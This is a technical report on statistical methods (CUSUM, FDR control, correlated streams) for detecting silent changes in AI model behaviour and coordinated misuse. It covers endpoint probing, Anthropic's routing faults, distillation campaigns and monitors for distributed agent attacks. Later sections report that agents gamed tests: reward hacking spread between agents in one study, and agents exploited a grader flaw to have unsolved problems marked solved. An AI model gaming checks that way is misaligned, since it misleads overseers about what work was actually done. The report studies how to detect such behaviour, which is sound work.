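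This tolerance weakens the guarantee when many streams change. If a fixed share of the streams changes, Cho's theorem requires the same average jump however many streams there are. Two earlier tests for independent streams can detect jumps half as large when the number of streams grows sixteenfold. This difference is consistent with the 1/r limit, because a guarantee that must hold under strong shared noise can't improve much as streams are added. *Change Point Estimation in Panel Data with Temporal and Cross-sectional Dependence* (2019) also allows both kinds of correlation and uses least squares to estimate the date of a single common change.

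### Counting unusual streams

Shared noise also causes problems for rules that count extreme streams, even when the pooled average looks normal. Suppose a shared influence accounts for a tenth of each stream's variance and pushes half of the 1,000 streams up and the other half down, so its effects cancel in the average. If the streams were independent, about 2.7 scores a day would lie more than three standard deviations from the baseline. With the shared influence, the count is about 6 on a day when the influence is at twice its standard deviation and fewer than 2 on a day when it is absent.

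Efron (2007) studied this effect in tests on thousands of genes at once in *Correlation and Large-Scale Simultaneous Significance Testing*. He showed that correlation can make the distribution of test results considerably wider or narrower than the theory for independent tests predicts, and that a single number summarises most of the effect. The number is positive when the centre of the distribution is too wide and negative when it is too narrow. An analyst could estimate it from the day's scores and adjust the thresholds.

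But real effects also widen the distribution. In simulated gene data, *Sources of variation in false discovery rate estimation* found that a larger share of genuine effects greatly increased Efron's number, while stronger correlation mainly made it more variable. Adjusting for the width, like subtracting the average, can therefore treat a real change as noise. *Solving the Empirical Bayes Normal Means Problem with Correlated Noise* (2018) develops estimates that allow for unknown correlations, which compare well with other common methods in its numerical experiments.

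Higher criticism, which looks for an excess of small p-values, is robust to mild correlation. Hall and Jin (2008) studied observations arranged in a line, with correlation that fell with distance, in *Properties of higher criticism under strong dependence*. If the correlation fell quickly, it had almost no effect on performance in large data sets. If it extended over long stretches, higher criticism behaved as though each block of neighbours contained only one observation. For example, if 1,000 customers formed 50 groups of 20 with nearly identical traffic, higher criticism would have about 50 useful streams.

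Hall and Jin also found that looking only at the largest value is more robust to strong dependence, although it is less sensitive when observations are independent. Differences between neighbours can be more powerful, because nearly identical noise cancels, so even a very small change in one neighbour stands out, but the analyst needs to know how far the dependence extends. *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise* (2009) makes the same point about the extreme case, where the noise is identical everywhere and easy to remove. Its modified version of higher criticism exploits the correlation. Gong and colleagues cite this work as a possible extension of their monitoring method, but their proofs assume independent streams.

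### Which guarantees survive

The table shows what happens to the main guarantees when streams are correlated on the same day but independent from one day to the next.

| Rule | Guarantee under same-day correlation |
|---|---|
| CUSUM on the pooled average | The ARL holds if the team uses the measured standard deviation of the average |
| Largest CUSUM | The ARL is at least as long as planned if the scores are normal and no correlation is negative |
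| SUM-CUSUM and the rules of Xie and Siegmund and of Chan | The ARL no longer holds with thresholds for independent streams, and the delay theory does not apply |
| Gandy and Lau's list of changed streams | The proof of the FDR no longer applies |
| e-d-BH | The limit on the FDR holds |

The largest-CUSUM rule keeps its ARL because positive correlation makes normal scores more likely to all stay below their limits, by an inequality David Slepian proved in 1962. The first false alarm in any stream therefore tends to come later.

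Gandy and Lau's method relies on the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. According to *Large scale multiple testing of correlations*, that procedure still controls the FDR under some restrictive kinds of dependence, and a version by Benjamini and Yekutieli does so under any dependence. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version is very conservative. With 1,000 streams, it divides the target error rate by about 7.5, so 5% becomes 0.67%.

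The e-d-BH rule of Dandapanthula and Ramdas needs no such correction. It requires the evidence factors to average at most 1 given the past of all the streams. Correlation between streams on the same day doesn't violate this condition, because the shared noise can't be predicted from earlier days. For normal scores, the team needs to know each stream's average and variance but not the correlations.

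The condition fails if one stream predicts another. Dandapanthula and Ramdas give an extreme example, in which a second stream contains the first stream's scores one day early. A milder case would be a news story that reaches English-speaking users a day before everyone else. The factors then have to account for the information in the leading stream.

The same approach gives a global alarm that remains valid when streams are correlated. It averages the streams' e-detectors and goes off when the average reaches 10,000, which guarantees an ARL of at least 10,000 days. But e-detectors grow exponentially with the evidence, so a few large ones dominate the average and weak evidence from the other streams adds little. By a rough calculation, the alarm would take six months or more to detect a shift of 0.1 in all 1,000 streams, even if they were independent.

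Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested e-d-BH on 100 streams with a correlation of 0.5 and heavy-tailed noise, which produces extreme scores much more often than a bell curve does. Twenty streams changed at time 101, half of them by 0.45 standard deviations and half by 0.9. The evidence factor used only the sign of each score, so one huge score could not create an alarm by itself. It multiplied the evidence by 1.5 for a positive score and by 0.5 for a negative one, so it averages exactly 1 as long as the noise is symmetric around zero.

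Over 1,500 runs, the FDR stayed well below 5%, and e-d-BH had flagged nearly all the changed streams by time 400. It flagged them sooner than a fixed threshold did, as it did with independent streams. When no stream had changed, it still had at least one flagged at time 200 in about one run in 1,500, with or without the correlation. The shifts were several times as large as 0.1, and the shared noise was drawn anew at each step, so the experiment did not test the harder case of shared noise that lasts for days.

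False alarms can also occur in large clusters even when their average rate is low. Consider 1,000 unchanged streams with normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.5 between streams, and a simple one-day limit that each stream exceeds with probability 0.001. On average, one stream exceeds the limit each day. But about once every two years, the shared noise rises three or more standard deviations above its average, and about 85 or more streams exceed the limit on the same day. In misuse monitoring, these would be innocent accounts that look like a coordinated group.

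## 2023 to 2026: detecting unannounced changes in model behaviour

In 2023, many ChatGPT users were convinced that it was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, one of the two models behind ChatGPT, on the same questions. When asked whether a number was prime, the March version was right 84.0% of the time and the June version 51.1%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

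*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the first version of Chen and colleagues' study, argued that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had lost ability. The first version had tested only prime numbers. The reply added 500 composite numbers and found that the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "composite". In the revised study, which used 500 numbers of each kind, the March model still did well. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. The reply used products of two primes with no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random, and most random composites have a small factor that makes them easy to identify as composite.

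The result for programs also depended on how they were scored. The June version tended to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. After Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, 52% of the March programs and 70% of the June programs worked. A team charting the score without this cleanup would have reported a collapse from the same answers.

Accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about four percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The share of answers that match a stored set is therefore a more sensitive score, provided the team knows how often an unchanged model's answers differ between runs. For GPT-3.5 on an opinion survey, 2.8% or 7.0% of answers differed between two runs of the same version, depending on the version, while 27% differed between the March and June versions.

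The study compared labelled versions, so it did not test whether anyone could detect an unannounced change. The changes were also very large by the standards of sequential detection. With 100 prime-number questions a day, a fall from 84% to 51% is about nine standard deviations, which any chart would detect on the first day.

### Three faults at Anthropic

A harder case began on 5 August 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long inputs, which gave worse answers. The error affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine load balancing change on 29 August made it more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.

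Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) while the model was writing.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation and did not open an investigation until late in the month. It fixed the routing on 4 September and had deployed the fix on its own platforms by 16 September. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), gives 17 September as the resolution date.

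Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because the results were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The faults also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

Suppose a classifier grades 10,000 randomly chosen answers a day, and misrouting a request lowers the grade of its answer by one standard deviation. The routing error then lowers the daily average by 0.008 standard deviations of a single grade, or 0.8 standard deviations of the daily average. By a rough calculation, a CUSUM set to give one false alarm in 10,000 days would detect this after about 22 days, roughly when complaints led to an investigation anyway. If shared noise gives the grades a correlation of only 0.0001, the delay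 rises to 40 days.

Suppose the team groups the same grades by server type and request length. About 80 of the 10,000 grades are for short requests on long-input servers, and their average is nine standard errors below that of other short requests. The team would detect the error on the first day, even if it monitored several hundred such groups and used a higher threshold for each.

Two even simpler streams would have needed no grading, though they are easy to choose only in hindsight. The number of short requests that reach long-input servers should be zero, so a routing log could have shown the error within minutes. Thai characters in answers to English questions are so rare that a small rise in their count would stand out, and Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters. Grouping grades by hardware, server type and model is a better general precaution because the team doesn't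 have to guess the symptom.

### Probing a model from outside

An auditor without access to logs can send fixed probe prompts at different times and test whether the answers still come from the same distribution. "Model equality testing", published by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, is a two-sample test that does this by comparing answers token by token. Its statistic measures how much more alike two answers are when they come from the same period than when they come from different periods. The auditor then shuffles the answers between the two periods many times, recalculating the statistic each time, to see how large a value chance can produce. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the original one.

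Whole answers are expensive to collect and vary a lot. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use the model's own probabilities instead. They send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. For each token i, they average these values over each of the two periods. The statistic is the mean absolute difference between the averages,

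S = (1/n) × Σ |average of token i before − average of token i after|,

where n is the number of tokens. Shuffling again gives the p-value. The probabilities themselves fluctuate between identical requests, because the result depends slightly on the hardware and on the other requests a server processes at the same time, so a simple check for equality would not work.

Many endpoints do not reveal these probabilities. Only 23% of those that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a method that needs only the model's output. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost tied. When the temperature, which controls randomness, is set to zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time,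 but on a border input it alternates between the two. Even a tiny change in the model can break the tie.

To find border inputs, the auditor sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those whose replies differ. The auditor then samples each border input 50 times as a reference. A test consists of three new replies to each of five border inputs. Its statistic is the total variation distance between the old and new token frequencies (half the sum of their absolute differences), averaged over the prompts.

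Three replies are so few that, even when two tokens are exactly tied, all three agree by chance in a quarter of the tests, which looks just like a broken tie. This happens on all five prompts in the same test only about once in 1,000 tests.

The table gives the yearly cost of an hourly test at GPT-4.1 prices and the test's accuracy on models that Chauvin and colleagues deliberately altered. Accuracy here is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one, so guessing scores 0.5.

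| Method | Cost per year | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | $146 | 0.67 |
| 100 algebra questions | $332 | 0.88 |
| Log-probability tracking | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Border inputs | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The last row comes from the later paper, which used more models and a wider range of changes. In that comparison, model equality testing at temperature zero reached 0.88 at a cost of $67 a year.

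Chauvin and colleagues tracked log-probabilities on real endpoints hourly for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of 189 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and which users might expect to stay fixed. None of the four providers they contacted would give details, although one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

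Chauvin and colleagues ran the border-input method once a day for 23 days on 53 endpoints and found lasting changes on eight. A public changelog confirmed one of them, showing that the provider Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger model. Eight changes in 23 days correspond to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, but with so few changes the true rate could easily be as low as one. The two studies also covered different providers, so the higher rate is not good evidence that border inputs detect more changes.

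### What a CUSUM would add

For the 189 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues compared the latest 24 hourly samples with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if S exceeded its recent average by 12 standard deviations and was above 1.0. A value of 1.0 means that the probabilities moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so they deliberately ignored the small changes that the method can detect in the laboratory. A lasting change can trigger an alarm only for about two days, because after that both windows contain only samples taken after the change.

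The paper names CUSUM as an alternative to explore. This estimate of the gain assumes a single token whose log-probability is normally distributed and independent from hour to hour. Shifts are measured in standard deviations of that log-probability. The difference between two 24-hour averages has a standard error of 0.29. Its absolute value has a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17, so a threshold 12 standard deviations above the mean is about 2.3. The CUSUMs in the table use a known baseline and allow one false alarm a year across all 189 endpoints.

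| Lasting shift | Adjacent windows | CUSUM designed for that shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Practically never | 67 days |
| 0.5 | Practically never | 4 days |
| 1 | Practically never | 25 hours |
| 3 | 19 hours | 3 hours |

Averaging over many tokens would make the comparison of adjacent windows more sensitive. If 20 tokens fluctuated independently and all shifted equally, the threshold would fall to about 0.7. In practice their fluctuations tend to be correlated, because a model that assigns more probability to one token must assign less to others.

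The table probably overstates the CUSUM's advantage. A threshold of 12 standard deviations would be much too strict for independent normal scores, but Chauvin and colleagues chose it for endpoints whose past variance was sometimes high. If an endpoint's fluctuations last for hours, a CUSUM adds them up along with any real shift. With a correlation of 0.9 from one hour to the next, the delay in detecting a shift of 0.5 rises from 4 days to about 53. A CUSUM would still detect small lasting changes that the adjacent windows cannot, but it would take weeks rather than days.

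*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, Stability Monitor, that already accumulates evidence in a similar way. It sends 800 short requests every few hours and converts the answers into vectors, which together form a "fingerprint". A two-sample test compares each new fingerprint with a fixed baseline, and e-values combine the resulting p-values over time. When the evidence passes a threshold, the system records a change and takes the latest fingerprint as its new baseline.

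In their tests, replacing the model, its version, its numerical precision or the software that ran it caused an alarm at the next fingerprint. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect, so the accumulated evidence revealed a change that single comparisons had missed. An unusual baseline fingerprint can make evidence build up when nothing has changed, as an inaccurate baseline can on other charts, unless the rule for combining the evidence allows for this.

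### Pooling endpoints

Nebius had 36 endpoints in the log-probability study. If new software shifted all of them by 0.1 on the same night, a CUSUM on their average would take about two days to detect the change, compared with 67 days for a CUSUM on one endpoint. This assumes independent noise and ten such charts, one per provider, that together give one false alarm a year. It also assumes that the shifts all have the same sign, which is unlikely for log-probabilities, and shifts of opposite sign would cancel in the average. SUM-CUSUM, with a chart in each direction for every endpoint, avoids this cancellation but speeds up detection less.

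Averaging all 189 endpoints would be nearly useless for detecting most of the suspected changes, because they occurred on different dates at seven providers. Averaging shrinks a change in one endpoint by a factor of 14. Pooling can also make a change in the shared route look like a change in the models. On 24 September 2025, GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter began to reject requests for fewer than 16 tokens of output, although OpenAI's own API still accepted them. A gateway could also alter every probe in ways less obvious than this.

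Leshin and colleagues use pooling differently. They compare each provider of a model with the combined answers of all the others, then divide that provider's distance from the others by the median distance. A ratio of 2 means that the provider is twice as far from the others as the median provider is. This shows which provider has departed from the rest but, like any method that relies on a comparison group, it cannot detect a change that affects all of them equally.

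### What the probes miss

A probe can detect a change only if the change affects the probe's own requests. During the first weeks of Anthropic's routing error, an hourly probe of Sonnet 4 would have reached a wrong server about once every five days. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got many bad answers while others got none.

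Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the company's coding product and related tools. They did not affect the API, so a probe of the API in spring 2026 would have missed them. One change lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another had a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The third was an instruction to write shorter answers, which Anthropic had tested for several weeks without finding a regression. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after releasing it.

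A fall in pass rate from 70% to 67% on a 500-question test is easy to miss because it is about 1.5 standard errors. A CUSUM on daily runs, set to give one false alarm in 10,000 days, would take about eight days to detect it. Asking the same questions each day reduces the noise and shortens the delay somewhat.

Users' records can reveal changes that API probes cannot detect. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files from the coding product and found that the model had shifted from researching first towards editing first. Anthropic's account did not confirm every finding, but it closely matched the reported symptoms.

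The choice of prompts matters just as much. A safety filter that runs separately from the model would not change the probabilities after "x". Suppose sensitive questions make up 3% of traffic, and the secret filter adjustment raises refusals only on these, from 52.5% to 55.8%. The overall refusal rate would then rise from 4% to 4.1%. An auditor who sends 1,000 ordinary requests a day would need about 300 days to detect the adjustment, compared with about four days for one who sends 1,000 sensitive questions a day. As with border inputs, the most informative prompts are those the system is about equally likely to refuse or answer.

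Companies that build on a model can likewise keep a separate score for each kind of failure that would harm them. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, tried this with 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models. Database and login code stayed stable across versions, while tasks that required a strict data format often broke. A single average could have hidden this difference. One function passed every test one day and failed one test the next day. Chishti and colleagues suggest that an unannounced infrastructure change was the cause, but with only three to five runs per prompt, ordinary randomness is at least as plausible.

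### Changes in the model and changes in its users

A provider can monitor real traffic, which covers far more situations than any set of probes, but the scores then also depend on the users. Xie lists the prompts, the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools and its refusal policy as separate places where drift can begin. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) distinguishes silent updates by the provider from drift in users' requests, and warns that monitoring technical error rates detects neither.

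A change in traffic and a change in the filter can have the same effect on the average refusal rate. If the filter stays the same but sensitive questions grow from 3% to 3.2% of traffic, the overall refusal rate rises to 4.1%, just as it does after the filter adjustment.

To tell them apart, the analyst can calculate the refusal rate within each category of request and combine the rates with fixed weights:

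adjusted rate = Σ (baseline share of category c) × (today's refusal rate in category c).

The adjusted rate stays at 4% when only the mix of questions changes, but rises to 4.1% when the filter changes. Health regulators make the same kind of adjustment for patients' ages, and it has the same weakness. If users start asking more extreme questions within the sensitive category, the adjusted rate rises even though the filter hasn't changed.

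A provider that keeps old versions can do better by running the same requests through the old and current systems. Suppose it replays 10,000 of today's requests, and the adjustment turns ten answers into refusals. If random variation also changes 20 outcomes in each direction, the difference in refusals has a standard deviation of about 7. With separate samples of 10,000 requests for each system, the standard deviation would be about 28. Replaying works less well for long conversations, because users wrote their later messages in response to the original answers. Privacy rules may also forbid replaying requests.

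### Fixed and moving baselines

Some systems are meant to change, such as an agent (a model that acts on its own, often with tools and a memory) that learns new facts every day. A chart with a fixed baseline will eventually flag that learning as a fault. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) studied this in a small simulation. Five agents exchanged answers to 50 questions, ten of which had correct answers that changed over time. The researchers reduced the agents' answers at each step to a single number and plotted it on a Shewhart chart.

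As the agents learned, the chart gave repeated false alarms when its limits came from an early calibration period, but few when the limits were recalculated from the most recent 200 steps. Helm and colleagues then made one agent start giving bad answers. The chart with recalculated limits clearly detected an abrupt change. When the change was gradual, the limits moved with it, and the chart raised few alarms while the other agents' accuracy fell and remained lower.

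The moving reference causes the problem, so replacing the Shewhart chart with a CUSUM does not remove it. Helm and colleagues prove that, under simple assumptions, a chart with moving limits can detect a lasting shift only until the reference window has filled with data from after the shift. From then on, it gives alarms at the ordinary false-alarm rate. A CUSUM with a moving reference accumulates some evidence before the window fills, while one with a fixed reference also accumulates changes from legitimate learning. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can ignore all honest adaptation and still catch every adversary. Their charts used data from the whole run to place each point, which a live monitor could not do.

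How long must the window be to catch an abrupt shift? If the baseline is the average of the last w days, a shift of δ appears in full at first and then shrinks steadily to nothing over w days. A CUSUM designed for δ gains δ²w/8 on average before its sum starts to fall again. To reach a threshold h, it therefore needs a window of about

w = 8h/δ².

For one stream of the running example, the window has to be 3,200 days long, so a moving baseline is impractical for detecting a shift of 0.1 in a single account. For the average of 1,000 independent streams, nine days are enough. If the correlation between streams is 0.01, the window has to be about 74 days. Pooling makes a moving baseline usable for abrupt changes that affect all accounts, but not for slow ones.

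For probes of a model that should not be learning, a fixed baseline is better because slow drift from the last approved version still accumulates. The team can replace the baseline after a documented release or an investigated alarm, and keep the old ones for comparison. For agents with a memory, a team could run one chart with a moving baseline to detect sudden changes and another with a fixed baseline, reviewed at intervals to decide whether the accumulated change is acceptable.

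### Changes that spread from agent to agent

Behaviour can also change without any update to the model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, built networks of 256 agents that worked on programming problems. Each problem included one test that correct code could not pass, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. Every agent saw six neighbours' work from the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest.

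When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other 191 agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The model's weights stayed the same, so a test of the model on its own could not have found the cause. In teams with no earlier work to look at, 2 of 314 agents cheated.

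Within one such network, simply counting the cheats would have been enough to detect the rise. At a baseline rate of 2%, about four of the 191 agents cheat in a round, with a standard deviation of about two. A rate of 11% means about 21 cheats, almost nine standard deviations above the baseline. But among 100,000 agents with the same baseline, those 17 extra cheats would raise the total by only 0.4 standard deviations. To detect them, an operator would have to group the agents by whose work they can see. Similarly, Anthropic's routing error would have stood out in a group defined by server type.

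The spread of cheating between agents also violates assumptions behind the methods for many streams. The agents change at different times, so there is no single changepoint to estimate. One agent's behaviour predicts its neighbours' behaviour in the next round, and the evidence factors in e-d-BH would have to account for this dependence. An operator can still use this pattern by charting the difference in cheating rates between agents that have just seen a cheat and agents that haven't. This difference can be large while the overall rate is still low, but agents that share a faulty test may also cheat for the same reason without copying each other.

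The shift may not last, either. When the agents in Vaid's networks moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated.

Even a large shift can end before a CUSUM detects it. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes Google DeepMind's account of 100 agents that worked on 71 open mathematical problems. They solved 37 in the first 57 minutes. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, the method for exploiting it spread through a shared library, and the agents got the other 34 marked as solved in 27 minutes. The rate of recorded solutions had roughly doubled. A CUSUM designed for exactly that increase, with one false alarm a month, needs a threshold of about 9, but its statistic would have reached only about 6 on average by the time the problems ran out.

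## 2025 to 2026: detecting misuse spread over many accounts

The best-documented cases of coordinated misuse are distillation campaigns. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, but a competitor who collects the answers through thousands of false accounts breaks the provider's terms. Most of the requests would look ordinary on their own.

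### Accusations of distillation

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 exchanges per account. Anthropic attributes 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, well above the overall average. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

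The signals Anthropic names are mostly links between accounts: shared payment methods, synchronised timing, internet addresses and the technical records that come with each request. The prompts were also very repetitive. A request to act as an expert data analyst becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations of it arrive through hundreds of coordinated accounts, even though a single one may look harmless. The report doesn't say how many accounts Anthropic checked, how long most of the campaigns had run before being noticed, or how many innocent users lost their accounts, so outsiders can't work out a detection delay or a false-alarm rate.

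OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, the internal working that users don't normally see. Johnson (2026) gives the company's figures in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. The activity began at a low level on 1 July and grew gradually. On 24 and 25 July OpenAI counted 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each. By 28 July, when OpenAI shut the campaign down, there were 15,000 suspicious users.

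OpenAI blames people working for Moonshot AI for a "core cluster" of the activity and says it is unclear whether the rest is related. Johnson points out that the company offered no technical evidence for this and declined to share more, for security reasons.

In the same month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had named. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026), alleges that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations on 9 September. It said that they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA,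 FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

OpenAI published a follow-up, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, in November. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), OpenAI now bans whole networks of linked accounts together, removing tens of thousands of accounts in some weeks.

If a team knows which pattern to look for, a CUSUM on the number of matching requests can give an early warning. To detect a rise in a Poisson count from λ₀ to λ₁ a day, the chart adds ln(λ₁/λ₀) for each request and subtracts λ₁ − λ₀ each day. Suppose 100 innocent requests a day match the pattern, and the campaign adds 10 on 1 July and grows exponentially to 8,000 a day by 24 July. A chart designed to detect a rise from 100 to 150 adds 0.405 per request and subtracts 50 per day. With a threshold of 9.2, which guarantees an average of at least 10,000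 days before a false alarm, it would typically raise an alarm on 6 July. Watching 10,000 patterns with the same overall false-alarm rate would delay the alarm by only a day.

This growth curve is invented, and the calculation relies on hindsight. OpenAI called the extraction method new, so its staff may not have known what to count. Innocent patterns can also grow this fast, for example when a new application becomes popular. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, says that detection based on content is also difficult, because each common method of extracting a model's reasoning has benign uses too.

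### Why accounts are harder to monitor than a model

A silent behaviour change affects streams that the team has followed for a long time, often many of them on the same day. A misuse campaign usually involves a tiny share of all accounts, and the team doesn't know which accounts belong together.

OpenAI's figures for 24 and 25 July illustrate how much this matters. Suppose each of the 16,000 prompts had an average suspicion score 0.1 standard deviations above normal, and a million accounts sent four prompts each over those two days. If the team knew which 4,000 accounts were involved, the average score for those accounts would be 12.6 standard errors above normal, assuming independent scores. The average over all million accounts would be only 0.8 standard errors above normal. As in the earlier calculation with 30 affected streams among 1,000, finding the group is most of the difficulty.

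Many of the accounts are also new. An account opened for misuse has no history of normal use, so the team has to compare it with other accounts of the same age and type. The signals that the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching include maximum use immediately after sign-up and heavy use relative to the subscription. Both suit this comparison, and neither requires a long history or access to what the user wrote.

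Account histories also stay short because providers ban accounts and the operators replace them. Anthropic describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. An account in such a network may carry requests from many people, most of them unconnected to the campaign. Its average score then understates how suspicious the campaign's requests are.

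Finally, the people behind a campaign can respond to what the provider does. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A shift may therefore end before a CUSUM detects it. Spreading the same activity over more accounts also weakens the evidence in each one. Tracking a statistic for each pattern of activity is more useful than tracking one for each account, because it remains usable when the accounts change.

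### A monitor that compares accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor of this kind for cyberattacks by AI agents. They call it "stateful" because it remembers earlier requests from other users. It handles each new request as follows:

1. A standard monitor, which is a language model that sees only the current conversation, gives the request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
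2. An embedding model turns the conversation into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors.
3. The system compares this vector with the centre of each existing cluster. The request joins the nearest cluster if it is similar enough, and otherwise starts a new one.
4. Each cluster keeps a list of its suspicious requests, without duplicates and in order of score. The system adds up the k highest scores and also checks that k earlier requests exceed a minimum score.
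5. If the total passes a threshold, a second language model reads the current request together with the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to refuse it. A high score on the current request alone also triggers this step.

Comparing each request with cluster centres instead of all earlier requests keeps the system fast. Few requests reached the second model, so about 99% of the traffic had almost no extra delay.

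Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 simulated campaigns hidden among 10 or 100 times as many benign conversations. They repeated the test with five different samples of benign traffic, and counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Benign traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
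| 10 times | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor did better in every comparison, but Brown and colleagues say that its advantage narrows as benign traffic grows. It caught 6.1 to 12.2 percentage points more campaigns than the standard monitor at the lower traffic level and 10.8 points more at the higher one, but these comparisons use different false-positive rates, so they can't show the trend. The false positives at a similar catch rate are better evidence. When catching about 85% of campaigns, the stateful monitor wrongly flagged roughly 3% of benign conversations with 10 times as much benign traffic and 4.3% with 100 times as much. The standard monitor judges each conversation separately, so more benign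 traffic shouldn't affect its rates.

On a real service, the ratio of benign to harmful conversations would probably be far higher than 100. Even at 100, the lowest false-positive rate in the table means a refusal in one of every 68 benign conversations, or about 400 refusals in a stream with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 benign ones. This may be tolerable if users can rephrase their requests, but not if each refusal leads to a ban or an investigation.

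The strongest support for comparing accounts came from a two-month exercise in which six people attacked the monitor and Brown and colleagues improved it. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate stopped rising after a few thousand tokens. The monitor also caught ordinary attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules, because the testers reused variations of them under different user names.

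### How it differs from CUSUM

Adding up the highest scores in a cluster resembles Liu and colleagues' order thresholding, which keeps only the largest CUSUMs. But Brown and colleagues set their thresholds on held-out data to limit the share of benign conversations that contain a refusal. They don't report an average run length (ARL), so a team can't tell how often a cluster would raise a false alarm over months of use.

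The sum of the highest scores also tends to rise as a cluster gets larger, even if nothing is wrong. With normally distributed scores, the five highest add up to about 10 standard deviations among 100 innocent requests and nearly 18 among 10,000. Twenty campaign requests, each shifted by one standard deviation, would give about 11, so a fixed threshold that catches this campaign would also flag any popular innocent cluster. The minimum score and the removal of duplicates don't prevent this, so the second language model has to clear these clusters. A CUSUM avoids the problem because an ordinary request lowers its sum.

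### A CUSUM for each cluster

A combined design would keep the scoring, the clustering and the final reading by a language model. It would replace the sum of the highest scores with the pooled chart described earlier, which is a CUSUM on the standardised average of each cluster's scores.

If m of the N accounts in a cluster shift by d, and their scores are independent, this average shifts by D = d × m/√N. When accounts disappear and others take their place, the chart continues with the new ones.

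The next table applies this to a phishing campaign that uses 200 of 100,000 accounts and shifts the daily score of each campaign account by 0.1. It assumes that the team divides the accounts into clusters of equal size, designs each chart for the right D, and accepts one false alarm per 10,000 days across all clusters.

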